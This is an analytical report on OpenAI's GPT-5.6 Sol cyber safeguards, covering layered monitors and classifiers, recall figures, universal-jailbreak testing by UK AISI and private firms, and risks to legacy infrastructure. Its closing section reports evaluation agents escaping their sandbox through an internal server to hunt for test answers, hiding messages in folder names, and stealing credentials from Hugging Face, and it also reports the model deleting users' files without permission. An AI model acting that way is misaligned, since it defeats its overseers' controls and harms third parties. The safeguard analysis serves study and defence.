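The bigger weakness in OpenAI's reply is that it emphasizes hardened targets, while the legacy-system argument is about organizations that are not well defended. A small water company with an old control system on the internet may have so little defence that limited hacking skill is enough to breach it. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations open to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The NCSC's head warned in *Cyber chief* that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

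OpenAI partly accepts this. It also designed its safeguards to stop moderately skilled people from indiscriminately attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems. A series of ransomware attacks on local utilities and small banks could do serious harm even if it never met OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe.

Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, said in April that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from cutting off electricity, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. That is a good reason to expect restraint from a government with something to lose, but less so from terrorists or from criminals who underestimate the damage they will do. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers had targeted industrial controllers at US water utilities, energy companies and factories, although that is far less serious than blacking out a city.

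### What nobody tested

None of the tests in OpenAI's card used an industrial control system or a core banking system, the software a bank uses to keep account balances. Irregular tested commercial hardware and software, but the targets it describes are things like phones and a database server. No other published test appears to have measured Sol separately on either kind of system.

OpenAI's tests on browsers and the Linux kernel provided evidence about the skills a worm would need, but for the other two routes the company relied mainly on its analysis of attackers. A bank's security chief who read the card in July would therefore have learned very little about the risk to her bank's most important system. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that Sol was dangerous to banks or power stations.

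UK AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, neither GPT-5.5 nor Mythos Preview could finish it, and both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it.

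Sol did about as well as that version of Mythos on UK AISI's main corporate network. If the ordinary network was also the harder part of Cooling Tower, Sol could probably have completed the range in some attempts. This is a guess based on one similar result, and testing Sol on Cooling Tower would have been much better.

In a later experiment, researchers at the security firm Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack on a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs machinery, so that it worked on another device. The attack exploits a flaw that has been public since 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the work showed how AI could make such attacks easier, but that there were still significant hurdles to repeating it without human guidance.

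In the consulting firm Booz Allen's isolated industrial laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). The models went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

The two results may be compatible. Many industrial controllers date from a time when only trusted machines could reach them, and they execute any properly formatted command. An attacker who reaches one may not need an exploit, and so can skip the step that Forescout found difficult. If so, some plants are protected mainly by their ordinary office network, which is the kind of network that Sol attacked well in UK AISI's tests. But Booz Allen published its findings in October, and they describe AI models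 as a group, so they are only indirect evidence about Sol.

There is less evidence about core banking systems. The IMF noted in May that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, though it expected this protection to erode quickly. The difference matters for Sol because most of its impressive results depended on having the source code, which OpenAI supplied in every exploit-building test and in VulnLMP, and Searchlight Cyber supplied for WordPress. An outside attacker usually doesn't have the code of a bank's ledger. However, many of the databases, web servers and operating systems that banks use are open source, and Irregular's zero-day was in an open-source database.

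### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

The same fact about source code helps defenders. A bank can give a model the code of the systems it wrote itself, and a vendor can do the same for its products, while attackers have to work without the code. For closed legacy software, the owner of the code should be able to find more flaws than an attacker with the same model.

There is good evidence that defenders can use such models well. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly count of security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, a handful of the largest US banks were using Mythos on their own systems, fixing scores of weaknesses and sharing what they learned with smaller banks that lacked access. OpenAI later offered Sol to defenders for similar work, including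 checking that patches are correct.

But fixing a flaw is usually harder than finding it. The same report says the banks' urgent repairs risked disruption for customers. If a model finds 40 flaws a month and a bank's engineers can safely test only ten patches in that time, the backlog grows by 30 a month. A bank that needs 60 days to roll out a patch may not be able to repeat the success of Firefox's developers, who can send an update to nearly all their users in days.

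A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, so a tool that helps both equally can still favour the attacker. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a bank that pays to find a flaw in a shared product bears the whole cost, while every other user gets some of the benefit. Banks may therefore spend less on searching than would be best for the financial system, which is a reason for regulators to organize joint searches.

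A head start for defenders can make up for some of this. In the patching example, suppose a bank used Sol to find a flaw on 26 June, the first day of the preview, and needed 60 days to repair it, finishing on 25 August. An attacker who got Sol on 9 July and needed three days to write an exploit would have one on 12 July. Without the 13-day delay, the attacker would have had it on 29 June, and the bank would have been exposed for 57 days instead of 44. The delay helps only organizations that had access to the preview, or whose suppliers did, and only with flaws found early.

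The bank would have needed a 57-day head start to remove the exposure completely. Defenders may get at least twice that against attackers who depend on open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. UK AISI found that the best open models trailed the leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. A four-month lag helps a bank only if it starts looking for flaws within the first two months.

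Some owners can't patch quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers, however much warning they get. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that when industrial systems can't be patched within three days, the better option is to take equipment off the public internet. This protects against undiscovered flaws as well as known ones. An owner can also shut down a vulnerable system until the patch is ready, but a bank could hardly stop payments for 57 days.

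Adrian and colleagues recommend limiting the "blast radius" of a breach, the amount of damage it can do. For example, a bank might keep its payment system on a separate network from its website, so that a hacker who exploits a flaw in the website can't reach the payment system. The IMF called such controls costly and complex but among the most effective defences. It also warned that emerging and developing economies, which have less money for them, may be disproportionately exposed.

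## What OpenAI changed before the public launch

OpenAI controls how much help an attacker gets from Sol, though banks and utilities can limit the damage. Safeguarding the model against misuse became much harder on 9 July, when access expanded from about 20 approved customers in the preview to the general public.

OpenAI had nearly all of these safeguards in place by 26 June. The system card for the public launch adds a few rules and the claim that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

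### How the safeguards handle a risky request

Suppose a man with an ordinary account and no connection to the delivery firm tells Sol that he is the firm's security engineer. He asks Sol to find flaws in the firm's parcel-tracking program, combine them into a full-chain exploit and run it on the firm's live server.

OpenAI's first safeguard was to train all three GPT-5.6 models to refuse prohibited requests, including when users disguise their intent or try a jailbreak. On difficult test cases based on real use, Sol followed the company's cybersecurity policy 98.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5. But Sol can't verify a user's story, so a false one may still get past this safeguard.

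If Sol begins to answer, an activation classifier may interrupt it. Activations are the internal numbers a language model computes as it produces each word, and the classifier is trained to recognize patterns in them that suggest harmful text is coming. When it detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, in which case the user notices only a delay.

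OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for Sol and Terra because activation patterns differ between models, and Luna has none. The classifiers might catch a harmful request worded innocently enough to get past a text-only filter. OpenAI gives no separate score for this layer and says only that it uses the pausing system for "higher risk use cases".

Every conversation also goes through a two-stage scan. In the first stage, a fast topic classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry. It doesn't judge whether they are harmful, so it would flag the firm's real engineer as easily as the attacker. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topic classifier, an updated version of the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and a new one based on activations. Content flagged by either one goes to the second stage.

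Using both classifiers should reduce the number of misses. If each missed 10% of relevant messages and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice, a message that gets past one is probably more likely to get past the other.

The second stage is the safety reasoner, a slower model that reviews the flagged content. It identifies which category in OpenAI's list of threats the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. Earlier messages can help with this. For example, a request to test a server is more suspicious if the user asked ten minutes earlier how to keep its owner from noticing.

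OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations. If the man keeps trying to chain exploits, his account may cross a threshold that triggers an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that he apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban him. A company that builds a product on Sol can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

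Some of these measures affect ordinary work. According to an OpenAI help page, extra checks may temporarily run on every request an account sends to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Activity in Codex can trigger the checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks stop after a period without risky activity, which has no fixed length.

OpenAI can tolerate an occasional mistake in this system because it estimates that a model gives an attacker meaningful help only over dozens to hundreds of turns. If the safeguards had an independent 5% chance of blocking each turn, an attacker would get through 100 turns without a block only about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the 100th power). The attacker could retry a blocked turn, but the account review looks for repeated attempts.

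The calculation fails if he has a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. He might then have almost no chance of being blocked on any turn. OpenAI therefore concentrates more on universal jailbreaks than on tricks that work on a single task.

Most of this design is older than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same sequence of refusal training, topic classifier, safety reasoner and account review. The main addition in GPT-5.6 is the use of activations.

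| Layer | GPT-5.5 | Sol and Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers that can pause an answer | No | New | No |
| Topic classifier | Yes | Updated, with a new activation-based version alongside | Updated |
| Safety reasoner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account-level review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What each kind of user may do

OpenAI lets any user ask for help with security education, debugging, automating a company's security operations, and "human-led" searches for vulnerabilities in code. So the firm's engineer can show Sol the parcel tracker's source code and ask whether the code checks the length of its input.

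Her request is no longer "human-led" if she tells a team of AI agents to hunt for flaws for three days and build a chained exploit from what they find. It then counts as scaled vulnerability research and chained exploit development, which OpenAI reserves for members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI had already introduced this restriction with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI prohibits some uses for everyone, such as developing and indiscriminately deploying advanced malware, or chaining exploits against other people's live systems. In May it said the activities it would continue to block for trusted users included stealing credentials and hiding inside a compromised system.

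The policy prohibits "long-horizon agentic vulnerability research and chained exploitation against live third party systems", but it is unclear whether "against live third party systems" applies to both activities or only to the exploitation. Applying it to both fits the rest of the system card better, because OpenAI offers trusted users that kind of research on systems they are authorized to test.

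OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, shows how the levels worked for the previous model. A user asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Under its default settings, GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool for detecting vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

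The user then asked to run the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 refused, even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group of defenders, carried out the attack on a test service. Companies hire people to attack their live systems, so such a request may be legitimate, but a mistake about whether the user has permission would be much more serious than in a laboratory test.

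For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had consulted a council of outside security advisers on where to draw these lines. The advisers wanted many kinds of authorized vulnerability research to remain available, including work on a user's own systems, on open-source code or in a laboratory, with outputs such as crash reproductions and tested patches. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders.

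OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. By the July launch, individuals could verify their identity and request access, and organizations could apply for whole teams. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* correctly says that the program offered versions of the models with "fewer safeguards". The July system card states that trusted access still included monitoring and did not permit the highest-risk help.

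Checking the engineer's identity doesn't establish that the delivery firm has allowed her to attack its server. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had authorization.

### What the launch card added

OpenAI published the preview card on 26 June and said it would update the card for the public launch. The two versions differ fairly little. They describe the same layers of safeguards, the same policy line and the same three routes to catastrophe. Both also report that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time (measured in A100-equivalent chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

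| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Launch card, 9 July | What the change amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of safeguards | Described | Described | No visible change |
| Blocking "roughly ten times more" | Absent | Present | New claim |
| Retrying a prompt on a weaker model | Absent | Present | New to the card, but probably in use earlier |
| Stronger account security for trusted users | Absent | Present | New to the card, but a rule since 1 June |
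| Limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions | Absent | Present | New statement, with no details |
| Sections on outside tests of the safeguards | Absent | Present | New account of tests, some of which began on 3 June |
| OpenAI's decision on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability | New decision |
| Sol's ability to carry out attacks | Broad wording | Narrower wording in one passage | Change of wording |

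The retry option lets people whose legitimate work sets off the safeguards send the same request to a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, instead of rewriting it. OpenAI's help page names Luna as that model and refers to GPT-5.6's arrival in ChatGPT as still to come, so some form of the option seems to have existed before 9 July, probably in Codex.

This is a sensible compromise, though Luna could still help an attacker. OpenAI rates Luna High in cybersecurity, and it lacks the activation classifiers. It was not far behind Sol on OpenAI's hacking puzzles, so an attacker with a simple task would lose little by switching. An attacker working on browser exploits would lose much more, because Luna's ExploitBench score was less than half of Sol's. Luna also has its own trained refusals, topic classifier and safety reasoner, any of which may stop the attacker again.

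The account-security rule protects against the theft of a trusted user's login. Individual members must turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of protections against phishing, to keep access to OpenAI's most capable models for cyber work. Otherwise, they go back to default access. Under the May rules, organizations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing.

OpenAI also wrote in July that it was taking "additional steps to restrict access to high-risk entities and in high-risk ...". It did not describe the steps or name any country or organization. The sentence appears in the passage on Trusted Access for Cyber, so the steps may apply only to that programme and not to ordinary accounts.

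In June, OpenAI determined that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period". In July, it determined that they were sufficient for general availability. This was a much bigger commitment, even though the safeguards it described were almost the same.

Even so, OpenAI may have thought the June safeguards were strong enough for the public. Altman wrote on 26 June that the company had been planning an open launch. If so, OpenAI was presumably ready to release Sol to everyone with roughly the protections it had that day, and it wrote the preview card to fit the restricted launch that replaced this plan.

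OpenAI changed the wording of its reason for making hacking skills widely available. In the June card's passage on cybersecurity training, it wrote that models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the July version of the passage, it compared finding and fixing vulnerabilities with "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

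The July version makes a much narrower claim, which leaves open whether Sol is good at attacks that sometimes fail, involve a human expert, or target poorly defended networks. UK AISI's results suggest that the narrower claim is more accurate, since Sol usually completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on an undefended company network. OpenAI included that result in the launch card but not in the preview card.

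OpenAI's announcement of 26 June already compared finding and fixing vulnerabilities with "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks", and the introduction to the July card still has the old, broad wording. OpenAI may therefore have edited one passage and overlooked the other, rather than retreated between the two dates.

The edit weakens the argument that follows it. In both cards, OpenAI concludes that broad access is "currently a net positive" because defenders gain more than attackers. That conclusion is plausible if models are poor at real attacks of every kind. But if they are unreliable only against hardened targets, that is little evidence about the risk to a small utility or delivery firm with weak defences.

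### What "ten times more" does and doesn't tell

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity "compared with previous models". It doesn't name those models or publish the number of blocks for Sol or the earlier models. It also doesn't say whether it counted requests, conversations or something else, or whether the figure comes from real traffic or a test. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, repeated the claim at launch but attributed it to OpenAI, so its report is not independent evidence.

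The number of blocked requests doesn't show how much harm the safeguards prevent. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests in a week. The old safeguards block 500 requests, of which 400 are harmful and 100 are legitimate. The new ones block 5,000. Even if they block all 1,000 harmful requests, they also block 4,000 legitimate ones. That is two and a half times as many harmful requests as before, but 40 times as many legitimate ones.

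Now suppose that the old safeguards caught only 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, the new ones catch 500, and neither blocks anything else. Blocks again increase tenfold, and all the additional ones are useful. But if the old safeguards were catching more than a tenth of the harmful activity, and the amount of that activity stayed the same, some of the additional blocks in a tenfold increase must be false alarms.

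Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that false alarms are a large part of the increase. OpenAI found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, and that the complete monitoring system caught about 80% of the risky cybersecurity material in a difficult test set. If GPT-5.5's safeguards caught a similar share in real use, they missed too little harmful activity to account for most of a tenfold increase. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures "can create friction for benign users" and offers the retry option as a remedy.

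OpenAI's claim of a tenfold improvement could still be true, because a test set is not real traffic and the reasoner is only one layer of the system. Someone with a universal jailbreak might have got almost everything past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and a tenfold improvement against that person is quite possible. OpenAI may have had such users in mind, since it makes the claim while discussing "adaptive attacks", in which people change their methods after being blocked. It also uses the phrase "potentially harmful", which may cover many dual-use requests it meant to block, such as scaled vulnerability research by users without trusted access.

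Higher traffic could also explain part of the increase. If OpenAI counted total blocks, and a stronger model attracted three times as many misuse attempts, a tenfold increase would mean only about 3.3 times as many blocks per attempt.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI made Sol's filters much stricter and accepted many more false alarms as a result. OpenAI describes its approach as "starting conservatively" and adjusting the safeguards after seeing how people use the model. That is a reasonable way to release a model with Sol's abilities, but the figure is better evidence that OpenAI was cautious than that the model is safe. To judge safety, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests still get through and what share of blocked requests are legitimate.

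It is also unclear when the increase happened. OpenAI first published the figure on 9 July, but the new activation classifiers were already in the preview, so OpenAI may have measured it then. In June, OpenAI said it would use the preview to test whether legitimate users could still do normal work, and use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. The preview therefore gave OpenAI a reason to loosen some safeguards as well as tighten others.

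### Whether the government asked for particular changes

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with US officials, but he didn't list them. No published account appears to identify a change to Sol's safeguards that the US government requested. OpenAI made additions to the launch card, but it doesn't attribute any of them to the government.

Noqta, a website that reported on the launch, lists the subjects of CAISI's tests as disallowed content, vision, destructive actions, cybersecurity and biological safeguards. The list closely matches subjects in OpenAI's own system card, so Noqta may have taken it from there. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show what CAISI asked OpenAI to fix.

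The restriction on high-risk entities and jurisdictions is perhaps the change the government is most likely to have requested, given officials' reported fears about Russia and China. But OpenAI could have added it on its own, or written down a practice it already had. The stricter blocking would also fit the administration's reported wish for adequate safeguards, but there is no more evidence that the government specifically requested it than there is for the restriction.

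The public knows more about the changes to Anthropic's Fable 5, which returned with a filter retrained against one particular jailbreak. OpenAI says it also changed Sol's safeguards in response to jailbreaks, but these were reported by UK AISI, part of the British government, over several rounds of testing.

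## How well the safeguards held in testing

OpenAI said in June that its safeguards should make prohibited hacking "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". Before the public launch, it measured how much harmful material its monitor caught, ran an automated search for jailbreaks, and let outside testers attack the system. The monitor missed about a fifth of the cases in a deliberately hard set. The outside testers found working jailbreaks, though they had inside information that a real attacker would lack.

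### How much the monitor catches

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. OpenAI published recall for Sol's two-stage scan in the preview card and gave new cybersecurity figures in the launch card.

| What the monitor checked | Cybersecurity, June | Cybersecurity, July | Biology, both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Generated answers | 81.0% | 79.8% | 89.7% |
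| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% | 94.8% |

The differences between the June and July figures are small, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI published no new recall figures in August, when it released revised versions of Sol and Luna with the same safeguards.

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. Some were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, and others came from its investigators, who wanted to be sure the system would catch them. The company added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in real use. The monitor probably catches a larger share of blatant requests than it did of these cases. But hard cases are the right ones for judging the risk, because an attacker who adapts after a block will tend to send requests like them.

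OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor wrongly blocked harmless requests in the same test. Recall alone is a poor measure of how well the monitor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because a monitor that blocked every message would have a recall of 100%.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, after the limited release, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Sol's safeguards looked much weaker on SecureBio's test than on OpenAI's, where biology recall was 94.8%, although the two may define "high-risk" differently. No outside group appears to have published both how often Sol refuses high-risk cybersecurity prompts and how often it answers safe ones.

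### What several layers add

A monitor that misses about a fifth of hard cases can still be useful if an attacker has to get past it many times. The July recall of 80.6% means the monitor missed 19.4% of these cases. If an attack needs five harmful answers in a row, and the monitor misses each one independently at that rate, all five get through about 0.03% of the time (0.194⁵), or once in 3,600 attempts.

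This assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the cost to the attacker "increases exponentially". Whether it does depends on what happens after a block. An attacker who can retry the blocked step needs about five tries per step on average, or 26 for the whole attack. One who has to start over after every block needs about 4,500.

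OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the account review. In the 26-try version, the monitor blocks the attacker about 21 times, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice him and restrict or ban his account. But the company publishes no figures on how quickly its reviews catch such accounts or how many they miss.

The bigger assumption is that the monitor's misses are independent across the five steps. If it instead missed everything from 19.4% of attackers and caught everything from the rest, its recall would still be 80.6%, but 19.4% of attackers would complete all five steps, about 700 times as many as under independence. We can't tell from recall alone which case applies.

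OpenAI's own figures suggest that misses tend to coincide. In July, the monitor missed 25.1% of harmful prompts and 20.2% of harmful answers. OpenAI doesn't define "overall" recall, but if it counts cases caught at either point, independent misses would have produced a figure of about 95%. The actual figure was 80.6%, less than a point above the figure for answers alone. Checking the prompt apparently added almost nothing, because the cases that got past one check usually got past the other. However, two checks on the same conversation are likely to miss the same cases, and separate steps of an attack may differ more from one another.

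Sol's trained refusals, another layer of safeguards, worked 98.1% of the time on difficult examples from real use but were much weaker against deliberate jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

If Sol fails to refuse 41% of harmful requests and the monitor independently misses 19.4% of those, about 8% get through both safeguards. The share could be higher if wording that gets past the model also tends to get past the monitor. OpenAI says it trains Sol's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike, but it does not say this about cybersecurity in either card.

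Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the monitor "far from perfect" in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, his review of the preview card. He still thought catching 81% would be a good next step if the figure applied to whatever gets past the earlier protections.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Layered safeguards are effective when the layers fail independently, and a universal jailbreak removes that independence. An attacker with such a jailbreak can exploit the same weakness at every step, so if he gets past the monitor once, he will very likely get past it again. The 19.4% miss rate no longer applies to him. If the jailbreak works on 99% of turns, he gets through five turns 95% of the time and 100 turns about 37% of the time.

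OpenAI is less worried about jailbreaks that work for only one request, because an attacker needs another jailbreak for the next step.

Mowshowitz objected that there is "a lot of middle ground" between the two. For example, a jailbreak that works only for one broad kind of task might still cover everything a particular attacker needs. He added that a single turn could last for hours or days, so an attacker might not need many. He accepted OpenAI's reasoning as long as attackers can't automate the search for new jailbreaks.

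In the later system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still gives priority to broadly reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that allow an important step towards severe harm. The Astra threat model includes repeated attempts, compromised accounts of trusted users, and activity that becomes harmful only in combination. A calculation based on five separate, recognizably harmful steps leaves out all of these.

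### The automated search

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks took more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip. The company then used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best attack it had found, letting the model take hundreds of actions per task.

| Test on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak and blocking turned off | 83.0% |
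| With the jailbreak and the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two results show that the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's skill. This matters because some jailbreaks impair a model too much for it to be useful.

The original safeguards stopped most of the attack, but it still succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, about an eighth of those it could have solved without blocking. That is far more than would be expected if the monitor's misses were independent. If a task takes 200 actions, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, that chance must have been only about 1%. Many actions in a hacking task are harmless, so the monitor had no reason to block all of them. Even so, 1% is far below a catch rate of four-fifths on hard cases.

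The fall to 0% shows that OpenAI fixed a serious weakness, and both cards give the same results, so the fix came before the preview. But the test covered only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes. Mowshowitz's description of a reduction to 0% "even against otherwise 'universal' jailbreaks" is broader than the test supports. The figure of more than 99% for Anthropic's retrained Fable filter has the same limit, because the government's testers measured it against one known technique.

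It would be more informative to know how often the best attack found by a fresh search succeeds against the improved system. OpenAI doesn't give that figure for Sol, though it said it would keep searching for attacks while the model was in use. For Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks to check that they still failed and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are much better evidence about attacks that nobody has found yet.

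### What outside testers found

Four private firms began testing the safeguards on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview opened, and continued for over a month. OpenAI doesn't name them, but says it has worked with them on many launches. The firms used both human experts and automated methods, and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks.

An attack had to produce prohibited output on several examples to count as universal. OpenAI then checked these attacks on longer tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, because it most wanted to block attacks that work over a long task.

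OpenAI says it addressed all the firms' findings before launch. It doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks the firms found, how serious these were, or whether the firms retested the final system. The work clearly improved the safeguards, but the public can't tell whether the firms were finding fewer problems by July or still finding them at the same rate when testing ended.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its safeguard testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

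The most important outside result on the safeguards is that UK AISI found more jailbreaks after each set of fixes. This suggests a more general weakness rather than an isolated mistake. OpenAI describes these fixes more cautiously than those for the private firms, writing that it "has worked to" mitigate the reported jailbreaks. It doesn't say that UK AISI confirmed the fixes.

UK AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, after six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated that model's safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Sol's new activation classifiers may have made jailbreaks harder to find, but the institute still found at least one in every round of testing.

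### How much the testers' access helped

UK AISI and the private firms had far more information than an ordinary attacker. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before deciding whether to block an answer. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. UK AISI also had the exact wording of the policy.

UK AISI's success doesn't show that a criminal could do the same as quickly, because its testers had information that makes it possible to search for weak points much more systematically. An attacker using ChatGPT sees little more than whether an answer arrives. If none does, he has to guess why, and each failed guess may count against his account.

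Giving testers this access also made sense because OpenAI wanted to find weaknesses before attackers did, and a tester with inside information can find more of them in a month. If even these testers had failed, it would have been strong evidence that the safeguards were robust. Their success is harder to interpret because nobody has published a comparison with equally skilled testers who had only ordinary access.

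Attackers far outnumber testers, can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and can share what they learn. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. If an outsider needed 50 times as long, five hours of work would become 250, or about six weeks of full-time work. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group, although OpenAI might ban the group's accounts before it succeeded.

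### Whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, but published only a summary because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check what may be the most important part of the argument.

OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which doesn't require them to be unbreakable. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. UK AISI's results are compatible with that aim only if the inside access saved the institute a great deal of work. The results also make OpenAI's ability to respond to jailbreaks more important. The company says it has a rapid-response team and will continue testing, but it can fix a jailbreak only after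 someone reports or detects it.

OpenAI's judgement is plausible for the three catastrophic attacks in its threat model. Even with a working jailbreak, an attacker would be held back by Sol's limited ability against hardened targets and would need skills and resources that no model supplies, so the decision doesn't depend on the filters alone.

The case is weaker for attacks on small, poorly defended organizations, which OpenAI also wanted to prevent. Sol finished most of its attempts on UK AISI's undefended company network, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a capable tool. Protecting these targets depends much more on jailbreaks being hard to find, which the testing gives reason to doubt. It also depends much more on OpenAI's account reviews stopping whoever finds one, and OpenAI has published no measurements of how well those reviews work.

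## What was seen after the public launch

From 9 July, anyone with an account could test OpenAI's safeguards. No press report appears to describe criminals or a foreign government using Sol in a real attack. The best-documented break-in involving Sol happened during OpenAI's own testing, with safeguards reduced, and a different model carried out most of it.

### Why few attacks would come to light

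The lack of reports is weak evidence that attackers haven't used Sol, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had unusually detailed records of the July break-in. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events and determined that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

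OpenAI found out what was behind the Hugging Face break-in only because the agents were its own. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

OpenAI can see what its users ask for, so it is better placed than any victim to notice misuse, but it also decides what to publish. One of its misuse reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), came out in February, four months before the preview. It notes that attackers typically combine AI with conventional tools and may use different models at different stages, so even an investigator who found traces of Sol might not know how much it had helped.

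If the public learned of Sol's role in only one of every 20 attacks that used it, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95 to the 10th power) that ten such attacks would produce no public report of its role. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that the catastrophes in OpenAI's threat model haven't happened, since a worldwide worm or a multi-billion-dollar bank theft would attract far more investigators.

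Some users reported accidental harm. Within days of the launch, several developers said GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor. OpenAI had warned in the launch card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it still rarely did so.

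### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an exploit-building benchmark. The models worked as agents, able to operate a computer for long periods without a person directing each step. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents began using a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet on 8 July, the day before Sol's public launch. They were looking for answers to the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

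The agents had been using Artifactory as a message board by hiding notes in folder names. On 10 July, an agent running the research model found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, another agent uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some of their own files, including credentials for the company's internal systems.

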